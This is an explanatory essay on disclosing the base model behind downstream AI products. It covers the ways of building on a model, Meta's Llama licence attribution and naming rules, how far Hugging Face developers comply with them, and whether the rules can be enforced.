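# Disclosure requirements for the base model behind downstream AI products

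## What is a base model, and what would disclosing it mean?

Base-model disclosure means stating which already trained AI model a newer model or product is built on. Many companies that sell AI assistants started from a model that another company had trained, and their customers often cannot tell. Several rules and conventions affect what these companies must disclose. Some laboratories include attribution or naming clauses in their model licences. The European Union's AI Act requires documentation from companies that supply or modify general-purpose models. Hugging Face, the main public repository of models, gives uploaders a field in which to name the parent model.

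A base model is a trained model that someone uses to make another model or a product. A finished chat model, for example, becomes a base model once someone builds on it. Engineers also use the term more narrowly for a model that has completed pretraining (the long first phase of training, on a very large body of text) but has not yet been trained to follow instructions.

Most of what a builder might borrow from a model is in its weights, the numbers (often billions) that training adjusts and that determine how the model turns an input into an output. Developers of open-weight models let others download the weights, while developers of closed models keep them on their own servers and sell access. *Economies of Open Intelligence* (Longpre, Akiki and colleagues, 2025), a study of downloads from Hugging Face, counts a model as derived only if it takes over another model's weights; sharing an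 architecture or code is not enough. This definition is clear, but it leaves out products that merely run on someone else's model. Disclosure rules have to account for those products too, so "derivative" here covers both.

### Ways of building on a model

Suppose a company, Larkspur, sells an office assistant called Lark and advertises it as its own. Lark is built on Boreal, a model from a laboratory called Northlight. (All four names are fictitious.) Larkspur could have turned Boreal into Lark in at least seven ways.

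The most common form of derivation is fine-tuning, which means further training of the base's weights on a smaller set of examples. Larkspur downloads Boreal, trains it on office correspondence and saves the result, so it has copied every weight and then changed them slightly. Longpre and colleagues had annotators trace which models the most downloaded ones were derived from, and supervised fine-tuning accounted for 21 percent of downloads, more than any other form of derivation. *modelDNA* (Bin Adil and Aamir, 2026), which describes a tool for comparing models' weights, draws on earlier findings that ordinary fine-tuning barely changes the direction of the base's parameters, taken together as one long vector, so anyone who has both sets of weights can see the resemblance.

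Larkspur can also adapt Boreal with less computation by freezing it and training a small extra set of weights, called an adapter. In the usual design, LoRA, the adapter replaces a weight matrix W with W + PQ, where P and Q are two thin matrices. If W measures 4,096 by 4,096, it holds about 16.8 million numbers, while a rank-16 adapter for it (P is 4,096 by 16, Q is 16 by 4,096) holds about 131,000. The experiments in *Slow Decay and Silenced Expression* (2026) used adapters of this rank and left the base unchanged. Larkspur can publish the adapter without releasing any of Boreal's weights, but Lark will not run without Boreal, and this dependence is a trace of the base model. The adapter must match the particular version of the base. *Audit Before You Merge* (2026) examined 80 randomly drawn public adapters, 40 for each of two model families, and only six passed an audit for the particular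 base the researchers had specified. Of the adapters that loaded at all, 66 percent belonged to a different base, which could be just another version of the same model.

Merging needs no new training. Larkspur takes one fine-tune of Boreal that writes good emails and another that handles spreadsheets, and combines their weights by arithmetic. One common recipe is

W = B + λ₁(W₁ − B) + λ₂(W₂ − B),

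where B stands for the shared base, W₁ and W₂ for the two fine-tunes, and the λs for how much of each fine-tune's change to keep. The parents have to be relatives: according to *Model Merging* (2026), all of them must be fine-tuned versions of one base. Since the result is close to a weighted sum, the recipe stays legible afterwards. Bin Adil and Aamir recovered the proportions of one public merge to within 0.011 of the values its maker had published.

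Quantization stores the same weights at lower precision, for instance four bits each instead of sixteen, so that the model fits on cheaper hardware. If Larkspur quantizes Boreal, it copies all of Boreal's weights and rounds them. Bin Adil and Aamir compared a four-bit copy of Mistral-7B, an open-weight model, with its full-precision parent using cosine similarity, which is 1 for identical directions and near 0 for unrelated ones. The copy scored 0.998 against its parent and 0.003 against an unrelated model of the same shape.

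Continued pretraining is at the heavy end of these modifications. The builder resumes the first phase of training on a large new body of text, often followed by reinforcement learning (training by reward for successful results). The coding company Cursor made Composer 2 this way from Moonshot AI's Kimi K2.5, according to the *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026). Larkspur again starts with all of Boreal's weights but ends further from them. Some structure still survives. Measuring the spread of the attention weights in each layer gives a curve across the network, and Bin Adil and Aamir cite correlations above 0.9 between the curves of parent and descendant, compared with roughly 0.3 to 0.7 for unrelated models.

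In distillation, the builder copies a model's outputs rather than its weights. Larkspur sends Boreal a large number of questions and trains a second model, the student, on the answers. Elon Musk admitted under cross-examination that his company xAI had used OpenAI's outputs in this way, according to Engadget's *OpenAI will pull its models from Cursor due to SpaceXAI acquisition*. If the student began from random numbers, it contains none of Boreal's weights, and Bin Adil and Aamir treat distillation as inherently undetectable by weight comparison. The student may also have a base model of its own. The Chinese company DeepSeek made its R1-Distill-Qwen models by training Alibaba's Qwen models on the outputs of DeepSeek's R1. The resulting models derive from both, but a comparison of weights will find only Qwen.

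The teacher model also affects how the student answers. *Retrospective Distillation Attribution via Normalized Response Similarity* (2026) tested two of these distilled models and twelve models that others had later built from them. In all 28 measurements, across two sets of test questions, their responses were closer to the teacher's than the original Qwen base's were. A student can also inherit traits that nobody put in the training text. If a teacher is prompted to love cats and then only continues sequences of numbers, a student trained on those numbers can become fond of cats. *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (2026) describes this effect, called subliminal learning, as most consistent when teacher and student come from the same model. But the experiments in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* (2026) also produced it between models that differed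 in starting weights, training data, size or architecture.

In the remaining case, Lark is a wrapper, meaning an interface and a set of hidden instructions. It sends every request to Northlight's servers, where Boreal answers it. Larkspur has no copy of Boreal, only access that Northlight can withdraw. Because Larkspur has no weights of its own to examine, the evidence consists of Boreal's answers and the traffic and billing records.

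Developers can apply these methods one after another. In *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem*, Laufer, Oderinwale and Kleinberg (2025) mapped the declared family trees of models on Hugging Face, and the tree under one IBM model held 147 models over five generations. If Larkspur quantizes someone else's merge of two fine-tunes of Boreal, it could truthfully name that merge as its base without mentioning Northlight.

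### "Our product", "our model", "trained from scratch"

Marketing tends to treat these three statements as equivalent. "Our product" is true of Lark in all seven cases, including the wrapper, because Larkspur designs it, sells it and answers to customers for it. "Our model" is more ambiguous, because it can mean that Larkspur owns the model or that Larkspur made it. Larkspur may well own the changes it made to Boreal, but a buyer who hears "our model" will probably think Larkspur made the model, so the table below uses that meaning.

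| How Larkspur made Lark | What it took from Boreal | "Our model" | "Trained from scratch" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning | All weights, then adjusted | True of the changes only | False |
| Adapter | All weights, unchanged | True of the adapter only | False |
| Merge | Weights of two or more descendants | True of the recipe only | False |
| Quantization | All weights, rounded | False | False |
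| Continued pretraining | All weights, as a starting point | True of the changes, which may be large | False |
| Distillation | Outputs | True if the student's starting weights were Larkspur's own | False if the student began from existing weights, otherwise open to dispute |
| Wrapper | Access | False | False |

"Trained from scratch" is the narrowest of the three, and South Korea has given it something like an official test. Guidance for the Ministry of Science and ICT's contest to develop national AI models asked for a domestic model whose makers did everything from design to pretraining, rather than one fine-tuned from a foreign model, according to Digital Today's *From scratch debate shakes Korea's sovereign AI foundation model project*. In January 2026 the ministry dropped Naver Cloud from the contest. Naver's model used weights from Qwen in its vision encoder, the component that turns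 images into numbers. The Korea Times' *Naver Cloud, NC AI cut from national AI foundation model race* (2026) reports the ministry's reasoning that a team may use open-source tools but must start from newly initialized weights and rebuild them with data it secured independently.

Many people thought this too strict. The Korea Herald's *Korea’s sovereign AI push stumbles over ‘from scratch’ rule* quotes Cho Kyung-hyun, a computer scientist at New York University, who called the decision regrettable and saw AI's strength in integrating diverse parts. Naver said it could switch to its own encoder at any time. Lee Kyoung-jun of Kyung Hee University thought the real issue was whether legal or proprietary limits could compromise independent use. These are fair objections to making "from scratch" a condition of public support, but a model with a borrowed encoder is still not built from scratch.

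The ministry's test also shows why distillation into fresh weights is a hard case. Lark would meet the condition on weights but arguably fail the one on data, since Boreal produced the data.

### Why the name matters, and to whom

Models can inherit security flaws from their base. *Vulnerable Models in the AI Supply Chain* (2026) reports that one model with a known flaw had 24 fine-tuned derivatives, only four of which had moved to a safer file format. Products on the same base also tend to fail together. In *Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets* (2026), ten forecasting agents running on one model were equivalent to about 1.4 independent forecasters, so a firm that buys a second assistant to check the first gains little if both run on Boreal. Choosing a different base only partly solves this. The same experiments found an error correlation of 0.40 between different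 models, against 0.68 between copies of one, and *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports 0.74 to 0.82 among GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini, which three rival companies developed. Licence conditions can also carry over to a model's derivatives. Laufer and colleagues found that declared licences tend to become more permissive from parent to derivative, sometimes contrary to the parent's terms, which a buyer cannot notice without knowing the parent. A product also depends on continued access to its base. Of 1,845 models that Korea-based accounts published on Hugging Face between January and August 2026, 864 were built on Qwen, according to Lee's *Nearly half of new Korean AI services based on Chinese foundation models* (2026), in which an industry official warned that sanctions or a sudden licence change could disrupt businesses that rely on such models. Wrappers face this risk more directly. In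 *Our decision on Cursor following its acquisition by SpaceX* (August 2026), OpenAI proposed 12 November as the date on which Cursor would lose access to its models.

Different people need this information for different purposes. A regulator wants enough detail to assign responsibility for a fault: which version of Boreal the product is built on, what Larkspur changed, and how much training the changes took. Larkspur can provide all this in confidence, so it might fully satisfy a regulator without telling its customers anything.

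Business customers have contracts and security reviews to consider. VentureBeat suggested that buyers of AI coding tools ask whether they know which model a vendor's product is built on, whether it matters for their compliance and supply-chain requirements, and whether the vendor meets its own licence obligations. In the survey that Lee describes, 80.2 percent of 102 small and medium-sized companies cited possible data leaks as a concern about Chinese models. This concern applies most to a wrapper, which sends each request to the model's maker, whereas a downloaded copy on Larkspur's own servers need not send the maker anything. A customer worried about leaks therefore needs to know how Larkspur built Lark as well as which base model it used.

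The end user, such as an office worker typing into Lark, has less time and usually no contract to consult, so a line in the interface would serve them where one on page 40 of a technical document would not. The public, finally, includes researchers, journalists and rival developers, who can compare claims across many products if the information is openly available. Even open disclosure can miss some of the public. Naver had disclosed the Qwen encoder in a technical report, according to KBS World's *Naver Defends Move to Use Chinese Open Source in Multimodal AI Model*, but the news still broke as an accusation.

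### Five tests for a disclosure rule

Coverage is the range of building methods that a rule applies to. A rule that depends on copying weights covers everything from quantization to continued pretraining, but not wrappers or distillation into fresh weights. Hugging Face's metadata has a similar boundary. *Model Cards* lists four relations between a model and its base (fine-tune, adapter, merge and quantized version), with no label for a distilled model or a wrapper.

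The trigger is the event that starts the duty, such as the release of weights, a sale, a certain amount of further training or a request from an authority. A narrow trigger can exempt products that the rule otherwise covers. Suppose a licence covers fine-tunes, but its naming clause applies only to someone who distributes the model's weights. If Larkspur fine-tunes Boreal, keeps the weights on its own servers and sells Lark by subscription, the clause never takes effect.

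The audience for a disclosure may be the regulator, business customers, end users or the public. A duty to inform one of these groups often gives the others no information.

Whether a statement can be verified depends on who is checking it and what they have access to. Comparing weights is a powerful method, but it requires the weights themselves. *Who Built This Model?* (Chen, Shang and Liu, 2026) uses the geometry of weight matrices to tell models with a shared base from independent ones, and it assumes full access to both models' parameters. An outsider doesn't have that access to a hosted Lark, but an authority can demand more information. In the Korean contest, a panel of ten external specialists reviewed the teams' technical reports and training logs, The Korea Times reported.

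The sanction covers what happens after a false statement or a failure to disclose, and who can impose that consequence. Naver lost its place in a government programme. Elsewhere the consequence might be the loss of a licence, a fine, the removal of a web page or bad press. A company will not treat these alike when it weighs them against the value of calling a model its own.

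## What do the Llama licences require a derivative to say?

Llama is Meta's family of open-weight language models. Since April 2024, its licences have required anyone who releases something built on a Llama model to credit Llama publicly, and anyone who releases a new model made using Llama to begin that model's name with "Llama". Each release has its own licence, so a builder's duties depend on the version used. The current wording dates from Llama 3.1, released in July 2024.

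Section 1.b.i of Meta's *Llama 3.2 Community License Agreement* (2024) sets out the duties. Anyone who distributes or makes available the "Llama Materials", a derivative work of them, or a product or service that contains any of them must supply a copy of the licence agreement and "prominently display" the words "Built with Llama". The Llama Materials are the models, including their weights and code, and the documentation. Anyone who uses the Llama Materials or their outputs to "create, train, fine tune, or otherwise improve an AI model" and then releases that model must give it a name that begins with "Llama". None of these duties depends on the size of the builder's business, unlike the attribution clause in Moonshot's Kimi licence.

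### Supplying the agreement

The copy of the agreement has to go "with any such Llama Materials". For a download, the developer can put the licence file next to the weights. The requirement is harder to apply to a hosted service, because its users never receive any Llama Materials. Meta still expects the developer to provide the agreement, but considers a link enough. In an example from its *Troubleshooting & FAQ* for developers, a company releases a tool built with Llama 3.1 and provides the agreement, or a link to it, with the tool's materials.

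The title of the linked agreement gives the version, such as Llama 3.1, while the badge shows only that a tool uses some Llama model. Section 1.b.iii also requires developers to keep a "Notice" text file, which gives the version too, in every copy of the Llama Materials they distribute. Neither the agreement nor the notice gives the model's size. Most people who open such files are developers or lawyers.

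### Displaying "Built with Llama"

Meta lets the builder put the badge in any one of five places: a related website, the user interface, a blog post, an about page or the product documentation. A company can therefore comply by putting it on an about page, without mentioning Llama in the product itself.

The word "prominently" slightly limits where the required words can go. Meta accepts an about page that announces a new tool and mentions Llama in the first few sentences, or a blog post with the words in its title, subtitle or opening. It would not accept a four-page article that mentioned Llama only on the last page or in a footnote. These examples concern where the words appear on a page and don't require that many users visit it.

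The security company CrowdStrike displays "Built with Llama" on a legal-notices page in its product documentation, which is one of the locations the licence permits. The words are at the top of an entry under the heading for third-party licences, directly above the Llama 3.1 agreement from Meta (2024). A customer's security team or a journalist using a search engine would probably find them, but an employee using the product has little reason to open that page.

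The badge also identifies only a family of models. A product built on a small Llama 3.2 model and one built on the 405-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 model would both display "Built with Llama". To find out whether a reported flaw affects a product, a buyer would have to ask the vendor which exact model it uses.

### Putting "Llama" first in the name

The naming rule is harder to satisfy without drawing attention, because a model's name appears wherever people list, download or compare the model. The rule applies only if a developer uses Llama or its outputs to make or improve an AI model and then distributes that model or makes it available, so a purely private experiment can have any name.

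The licence sets no minimum for how much Llama must contribute before the naming requirement applies. Meta gives the example of a developer who needs extra pretraining data, generates it with Llama 3.1-405B and trains a separate model on it. Meta accepts "Llama Xxxx" as a name for the result, so the name doesn't have to include the version or size. On its face, "otherwise improve" also covers a developer who used Llama only to grade another model's answers during training. The grades would be outputs, so the finished model would need "Llama" at the start of its name.

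The text is less clear about whether it binds people who get Llama outputs from someone else. A person accepts the agreement by clicking a button, or by using or distributing any part of the Llama Materials, and the definition of those materials does not include outputs. Suppose Larkspur never uses a Llama model but trains Lark on Llama outputs that a stranger has published. Larkspur has done what the naming rule describes, but it is hard to see when it agreed to that rule.

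If a second company fine-tunes Larkspur's fine-tune of Llama, it clearly must display the badge, because the display rule expressly covers derivative works. The naming rule mentions only the Llama Materials and their outputs, so whether the company must also use the name depends on whether the twice-altered weights count as a "portion" of the Llama Materials. Counting them as a portion seems the natural reading, but a company could contest it.

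The naming rule requires developers to use Meta's trademark, so the licence also has to permit that use. Section 5(a) grants no trademark licence except for "reasonable and customary use" in describing and redistributing the Llama Materials, and for use of "Llama" solely to comply with the naming rule, subject to Meta's brand guidelines. Larkspur could call a fine-tuned model Llama Lark, but it could not rely on Section 5(a) to sell an app under the name Llama Office, or to put "Llama" on a model that used nothing from Meta.

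Under the same section, any goodwill from use of the name belongs to Meta, so the rule works as advertising as well as disclosure. Under section 5(b), developers still own the modifications and derivative works they make, subject to Meta's ownership of the original.

### How the wording changed

These duties arrived in stages. Every version in the table also requires a copy of the agreement and the Notice file.

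| Version | Date | Public badge | Model name must begin with | Using outputs to improve other language models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 | July 2023 | None | No rule | Prohibited |
| Llama 3 | 18 April 2024 | "Built with Meta Llama 3" | "Llama 3" | Prohibited |
| Llama 3.1 | 23 July 2024 | "Built with Llama" | "Llama" | Allowed, if the name complies |
| Llama 3.2 | 25 September 2024 | "Built with Llama" | "Llama" | Allowed, if the name complies |
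| Llama 3.3 | 6 December 2024 | "Built with Llama" | "Llama" | Allowed, if the name complies |
| Llama 4 | 5 April 2025 | "Built with Llama" | "Llama" | Allowed, if the name complies |

The attribution section of Meta's *LLaMA License Agreement*, which governed the first, research-only release in 2023, required distributors to include a copy of the licence and a copyright notice. Meta's *Llama 2 Community License Agreement* required the same two things. A company could fine-tune Llama 2 and advertise the result widely under a new name, while mentioning Llama only in the licence files that came with the weights. If the company kept the weights on its own servers, customers might not see even those files.

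Llama 2's licence also gave no permission to use the Llama name beyond ordinary description. The *Llama 2 Community License Guide*, which the Korean telecoms company SK Telecom wrote for developers, therefore treats "Llama 2 Pro" as a prohibited name and "CustomLLM-Llama2-7B" as an acceptable one. The guide also lists a duty to indicate "Based on Llama 2", which the licence does not contain. Nine months after Llama 2, Meta began to require names that start with "Llama", the form the guide had warned against.

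Meta (2024) made that change with Llama 3, adding both the badge and the naming rule. The licence still prohibited developers from using Llama 3 or its outputs to improve "any other large language model", except Llama 3 and its derivatives. Meta now describes the old prohibition as covering any AI model, but the text covers only large language models. The naming rule was of little use against distillation, because a developer who had trained an unrelated language model on Llama 3's outputs was already violating the licence, and putting "Llama 3" in the model's name would have drawn attention to the breach.

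Meta's *Llama 3.1 Community License Agreement* (2024) replaced the ban on using Llama to improve other models with a duty to disclose. *Llama 3 versus LLama 3.1 License Terms*, a marked-up comparison of the two texts, shows that Meta deleted the ban and added "or any outputs or results" to the naming rule. Developers may now distil Llama into a model of any origin if the released model's name begins with "Llama". The naming rule therefore covers distillation, the one way of building on a model that comparing weights cannot detect. It also gives honest developers a lawful way to disclose distillation, which the earlier licences did not.

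Meta made two smaller changes at the same time, and both reduced what a reader learns. It dropped the number 3 from the badge and the name, so neither shows the Llama generation anymore. It also changed the display rule to cover a product that "contains" Llama, rather than one that "uses" it. *Llama 3 versus LLama 3.1 License Terms* describes this as tighter language about which uses trigger the duties.

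The new verb, "contains", matters most for wrappers. A wrapper certainly uses Llama, but it is doubtful whether it contains Llama. In its guidance, Meta instead applies the duty to anything "built on or incorporates" Llama, and "built on" easily covers a wrapper. A wrapper company that wanted to avoid the badge would point to the licence, because that is the document it agreed to.

The clause has the same wording in the 3.2 licence, Meta's *Llama 3.3 Community License Agreement* (2024) and Meta's *Llama 4 Community License Agreement* (2025). Later licences do not replace earlier ones for models already released, so a company that fine-tunes the original Llama 3 today must still display the longer badge and use the "Llama 3" name.

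### The exception for integrated products

Section 1.b.ii exempts anyone who receives Llama from a licensee "as part of an integrated end user product" from Section 2 only, not from the attribution requirements.

Section 2 requires a company to ask Meta for a separate licence, which Meta may refuse, if its products and those of its affiliates had more than 700 million monthly active users in the month before a Llama version came out. An exception covers customers who buy products that contain a Llama model. Without it, a company of that size might need Meta's permission to buy ordinary office software with a Llama model inside. The exception does not change the attribution duties in Section 1, and it makes no difference to the great majority of customers, who have far fewer than 700 million users.

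### Five cases

Suppose that Larkspur gives up Boreal and builds Lark with Llama 3.1.

If it fine-tunes the model and publishes the weights, all the requirements apply. It must include the agreement, keep the Notice file with any Llama Materials it passes on, and display the badge in one of the five places. The model's name must begin with "Llama", so "Llama Lark" is acceptable but "Lark" and "Lark-Llama" are not. The name need not mention 3.1.

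If Larkspur instead trains a separate student model on Llama's answers and publishes that model, it only has to include "Llama" in the model's name. Meta does not require the badge here because such a model might not incorporate Llama at all. But if the student started from Qwen's weights, the Llama licence would still require a name like "Llama Lark" and would not require any mention of Qwen. Readers could wrongly infer from the name that the model's weights came from Llama, when they all descend from Qwen.

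The duties for a hosted chatbot depend on whether the company has modified the model. If Larkspur runs an unmodified Llama model on its own servers and sells access to it as Lark, it is offering a service that contains Llama, so it must display the badge and provide a copy of the agreement or a link to it. It has not made a new model, so the naming rule does not apply. If Larkspur fine-tunes the model first, the naming rule may also apply, depending on whether a model has been "made available" to people who can only chat with it. The words are broad enough to cover hosting, but Meta mentions only distribution when it explains the rule. Even on the broader reading, the rule covers the model's name, not the product's. Larkspur could sell an app called Lark, list the model in its technical documents as Llama Lark, and put the badge on its about page, and most subscribers would never see the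 word "Llama".

An internal tool for Larkspur's own staff should trigger none of the duties. Llama 2's licence made this clear by referring to release "to a third party". Meta dropped that phrase in Llama 3, which allows a weak argument that a company "makes available" a tool to its employees. It is weak because the licence treats an employer as the licensee when its staff accept on its behalf, and a company does not ordinarily distribute something to itself. Sharing the tool with a sister company or subsidiary is riskier and may count as release, because Meta's guidance on European restrictions treats affiliates as separate parties with separate permissions.

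The customer of an integrated product usually doesn't have to disclose anything either. If an insurer buys Lark with the model included and runs it in its own offices, it is not distributing anything, so it doesn't have to display a badge, whatever its size. If it builds Lark into software that it sells to brokers, it is distributing a product that contains Llama, and the exception for integrated products does not exempt it from attribution. If it trains its own model on Lark's answers and releases it, it may also have to put "Llama" in that model's name. The insurer can't identify these duties unless it knows that Lark contains Llama, and Larkspur may have told it only through an about page and a link.

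Some European customers have a further reason to find out which model a product is built on. Meta does not allow companies based in the EU to build on its multimodal Llama models (those that also take images), but it does allow them to use finished products that contain these models. A European insurer could therefore use such a product lawfully and then breach the licence by modifying the model inside it.

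### Muse Glimmer and Muse Spark Open

Meta did not carry these clauses over to Muse Glimmer, the open-weight model it released on 10 August 2026. Hugging Face's *Meta is back with Muse Glimmer* (2026) describes it as a 30-billion-parameter model distilled from Muse, Meta's newer family, to run on people's own machines. Meta's *Muse Glimmer Model Card* (2026) lists its licence as Apache 2.0, which is a standard open-source licence.

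Apache 2.0 requires distributors to pass on the licence text and keep existing notices. It has no equivalent of "Built with Llama" and no rule about the names of derivatives, so if Larkspur fine-tuned Muse Glimmer, it could publish the result as Lark. It also gives no general permission to use the licensor's trademarks. The Llama 2 licence is roughly the same on whether a product's name or website must identify the base model, but unlike Apache 2.0, it restricts training on outputs.

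Developers welcomed the simpler licence, which also removed the public credit. Willison (2026), in *Introducing Muse Glimmer*, called it "clean" and the older Llama licences "janky". Saini (2026), in *Meta’s Bold Open-Weight Bet Is Meant to Muse Developers*, quotes Amanda Brock, chief executive of the industry body OpenUK, who said the model's licensing was "markedly different from Llama" because it had no commercial restrictions. Neither comment singles out attribution, and developers had other reasons to dislike the old licences, namely the 700-million-user limit and the use policy.

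The Hugging Face account arpecious offers a model called *Optime 30B* on a page that carries the model card for Meta's Muse Glimmer. The name contains neither "Muse" nor "Meta", which Apache 2.0 allows, but a derivative of Llama 4 with that name would break the naming rule. Visitors to the page can learn the model's origin from Meta's card, but someone who sees only the name in a list of models cannot.

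On 15 October 2026 Meta released the weights of a much larger model, with 816 billion parameters, under a new licence rather than Apache 2.0. Meta's *Introducing Muse Spark Open, The Most Capable US Open‑Weight Model to Date* (2026) calls it the Muse Model License and says it has "limited commercial terms". Financial Express' *Meta Muse Spark Open is trending on social media* reports that businesses with more than $20 million in annual revenue must sign a separate agreement with Meta before selling API access to the model, and that developers may distil it into smaller models. Neither account mentions a badge or a naming rule, but this is only weak evidence that the licence omits them, since a launch post and a short news story would both be likely to focus on the commercial terms.

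## Do developers follow the Llama naming rule, and can Meta enforce it?

Not all developers follow the naming rule. In the one large count of model names, more than a quarter of the Hugging Face models that declared the Llama 3 licence did not have "Llama" anywhere in the name. Meta can end the licence of a developer who breaks the rule, but a lawsuit would raise unsettled questions, mainly whether anyone owns copyright in a model's weights.

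### Names in practice

The Llama 3 licence required the names of models built on Llama 3 to begin with "Llama 3". Among about 760,000 models on Hugging Face, 3,335 declared this licence, and only 473 of those (14.2 percent) had names beginning with "llama3". This share probably understates compliance, because the search seems to have missed names with a hyphen, such as Llama-3-Groq-8B-Tool-Use. While 768 names contained "llama3" anywhere, 2,421 contained "llama". The other 914 (27.4 percent) did not contain "llama", and 384 of these had only "L3", which a specialist might recognise but a customer would not.

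The count leaves out developers who never declared the licence, and they seem less likely to have followed its naming rule. But some names fail the test only because they repeat Meta's own name for the model. A compressed copy published as Meta-Llama-3-8B, for example, does not have "Llama 3" first. There seems to be no comparable count for Llama 3.1 and later versions.

*Targeted Counterfactual Fingerprinting for Black-Box LLM Ownership Verification* (2026), a paper on tracing a model's origin from its answers, includes 13 derivatives of Llama-3-8B among its test models. Eight have names that begin with "Llama", four include the word later, and one omits it. The models aren't a random sample, so the proportions may not hold for Hugging Face as a whole. The table lists four of the derivatives alongside two well-known models from NVIDIA and DeepSeek.

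| Model | Where "Llama" appears | Fits the wording of the rule? |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-Nemotron-70B-Instruct (NVIDIA) | At the start | Yes |
| Llama-3-Groq-8B-Tool-Use | At the start | Yes |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-70B | Near the end | No |
| dolphin-2.9.1-llama-3-8b | Near the end | No |
| SparseLlama-3-8B-pruned_50.2of4 | Inside the first word | No |
| openchat-3.6-8b-20240522 | Nowhere | No |

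A "no" in the last column does not prove a breach, because Meta can privately agree to different terms with any developer.

DeepSeek's name includes more information than the rule requires. It gives the teacher (R1), the method (distillation) and the base (Llama), whereas a compliant name like "Llama Lark" could leave out the first two. Of the six names, only OpenChat's could lead someone to mistake the model for an independent one.

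The same paper lists a model called mistral_7b_0-3_oh-dcft-v3.1-llama-3.1-405b. The name suggests that its makers trained a Mistral model on text generated by Llama 3.1-405B. If they did, and had accepted the Llama 3.1 licence, the name should have begun with "Llama", as in the earlier example of a student model built on Qwen.

### When the licence disappears

Some developers drop the licence as well as the name, which makes a Llama derivative harder to find. *License Distribution on Hugging Face* (2026), a scan of about 2.9 million models by the analyst firm RedMonk, found no licence on almost 70 percent of them. RedMonk also warns that some models trained using Llama carry an Apache label that their makers had no right to apply. The scan counts these as Apache models, and anyone who searches for Llama derivatives by licence will miss them.

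When a developer declares a parent model, researchers can compare its licence with the derivative's. Laufer and colleagues compared 320,065 such pairs and found that licences tend to loosen from parent to derivative. The licences differed in 14.98 percent of pairs, and derivatives tended to move away from the Llama 3.1 and 3.2 licences. They suggest that market and behavioural pressures towards openness outweigh developers' fear of legal action.

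That may be true, but carelessness would produce much the same pattern. *They've Stolen My GPL-Licensed Model!* (2024) argues that many developers use ordinary open-source licences because model licences are inflexible and there is no standard way to publish models. The licence stayed the same in about 85 percent of the pairs that Laufer and colleagues studied.

Applications seem to drop the model's licence far more often. *From Hugging Face to GitHub* (Jewitt, Li and colleagues, 2025) searched GitHub for programs that load any of 9,112 popular models. It compared each model's licence with the licences in the program's files and, by its rules, found a conflict in 35.5 percent of 362,424 links between models and programs. In 84.9 percent of these conflicts, the model had a licence written for machine learning, the category that includes Llama's, and the program had a permissive one such as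 MIT. Only 0.4 percent of the programs that used a model with a machine-learning licence kept a licence of that kind. Choosing a different licence for the program could resolve 86.4 percent of the conflicts on paper, which again suggests carelessness more than deep incompatibility.

These figures don't measure how often developers breach the Llama licence. The rate fell to 1.1 percent when the researchers applied an earlier study's rules for what counts as a conflict, and was 3.2 percent under the European Commission's rules. The Llama licence doesn't stop developers from putting an MIT licence on their own code, provided they also meet Meta's conditions for any Llama Materials they pass on. Many of these programs probably include only code that downloads the model when the program is run, and it is arguable whether such a program "contains" Llama. The audit did not count badges or check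 model names.

### Developers' objections

In *llama3.1 license restrictions*, the Hugging Face user Araki objected that the rule ignores how much Llama contributed to a model. In one of Araki's examples, a developer writes pairs of broken and corrected sentences by hand and fine-tunes Llama on them to make a grammar corrector. The developer then runs a dataset through the corrector and trains another model on the result. That model's name would have to begin with "Llama", even if Llama had only fixed some commas in its training data. Araki seems to be right, since the licence sets no minimum contribution.

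Araki also feared that a website would need the "Built with Llama" badge if Llama had fixed its layout code, and that a YouTube video would need it if Llama had written its description. This reading is probably wrong, as Araki admits it may be, because using Llama's outputs alone does not require the badge. Araki worried more broadly that developers would choose weaker models with fewer conditions and the field would lose a good one.

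Araki pointed to Apache 2.0, which keeps the credit in the files, as a better arrangement. But developers often leave that credit out too. *Permissive-Washing in the Open AI Supply Chain* (Jewitt, Rajbahadur and colleagues, 2026) examined 4,077 models labelled with the MIT, Apache 2.0 or BSD licence. These licences require anyone who redistributes the work to keep the licence text and notices, but 95.8 percent of the models lacked the full text. Even when a model had the text and a copyright notice, only 5.75 percent of the applications that used it kept the notice. Application developers know how to handle licences, since 74.2 percent of the applications had complete paperwork of their own, but they rarely carry over anyone else's. The best argument for Meta's more intrusive rule is that a name is harder to lose, because people need it to find and load the model.

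A reader's comment on the newsletter Interconnects quotes the view that naming is "a non-factor" because most companies building on open models will not release their own. The reader wondered whether the badge might still have an effect, and thought the naming rule presumably kept companies that trained a model on Llama's outputs from branding it as their own. The rule can do that only for models that companies release, and only if they expect some consequence for ignoring it.

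### Breach of contract

Meta's most direct claim would be for breach of contract. Under California law, which governs the agreement, Meta would have to show that the developer accepted the terms, broke them and caused Meta a loss.

Meta can easily show that a developer accepted the licence if the developer clicked "I Accept". Someone who downloaded the weights from another user's copy may never have done so, and Meta would have to rely on the licence's statement that any use or distribution counts as acceptance. US courts generally enforce such terms only against people who had reasonable notice of them, so a licence file next to the weights would help Meta.

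Meta can usually show a breach from the model's name alone, although in a distillation case it would also have to prove that the developer used Llama's outputs. Its loss is harder to prove. Damages might be small, because Meta gives the weights away and the agreement sets no payment for leaving "Llama" out of the name. Meta would gain more from a court order to rename the model. But the agreement gives California's courts exclusive jurisdiction, and Meta might need a foreign court to enforce the order if the developer had no presence or assets in the United States.

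Peter Henderson and Mark Lemley doubt that claims of this kind would succeed. In *The Mirage of Artificial Intelligence Terms of Use Restrictions* (2024), they argue that copyright largely does not protect model weights or outputs, so it is unclear whether a model's developer has anything to license. They think a contract claim might then fail too, because federal copyright law can override state-law claims that are in effect copyright claims, and they see recent decisions moving in that direction. They observed that no model developer had yet sought damages or an injunction under such terms, although some had suspended users' accounts. There appears to be no record since then of Meta suing over a derivative's name, but it could have written to developers privately.

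Much of Henderson and Lemley's policy argument concerns terms that restrict research or competition. It is weaker against the naming rule, which since Llama 3.1 has let developers train competing models as long as they give credit. Their point about federal law could still apply to the rule.

Duan, Du and colleagues (2025), in *Current Model Licensing Practices are Dragging Us into a Quagmire*, take breaches of model licences more seriously. They list three counterarguments: that copyright may not cover models, that people need not follow a licence they never signed or explicitly accepted, and that distillation creates no derivative work.

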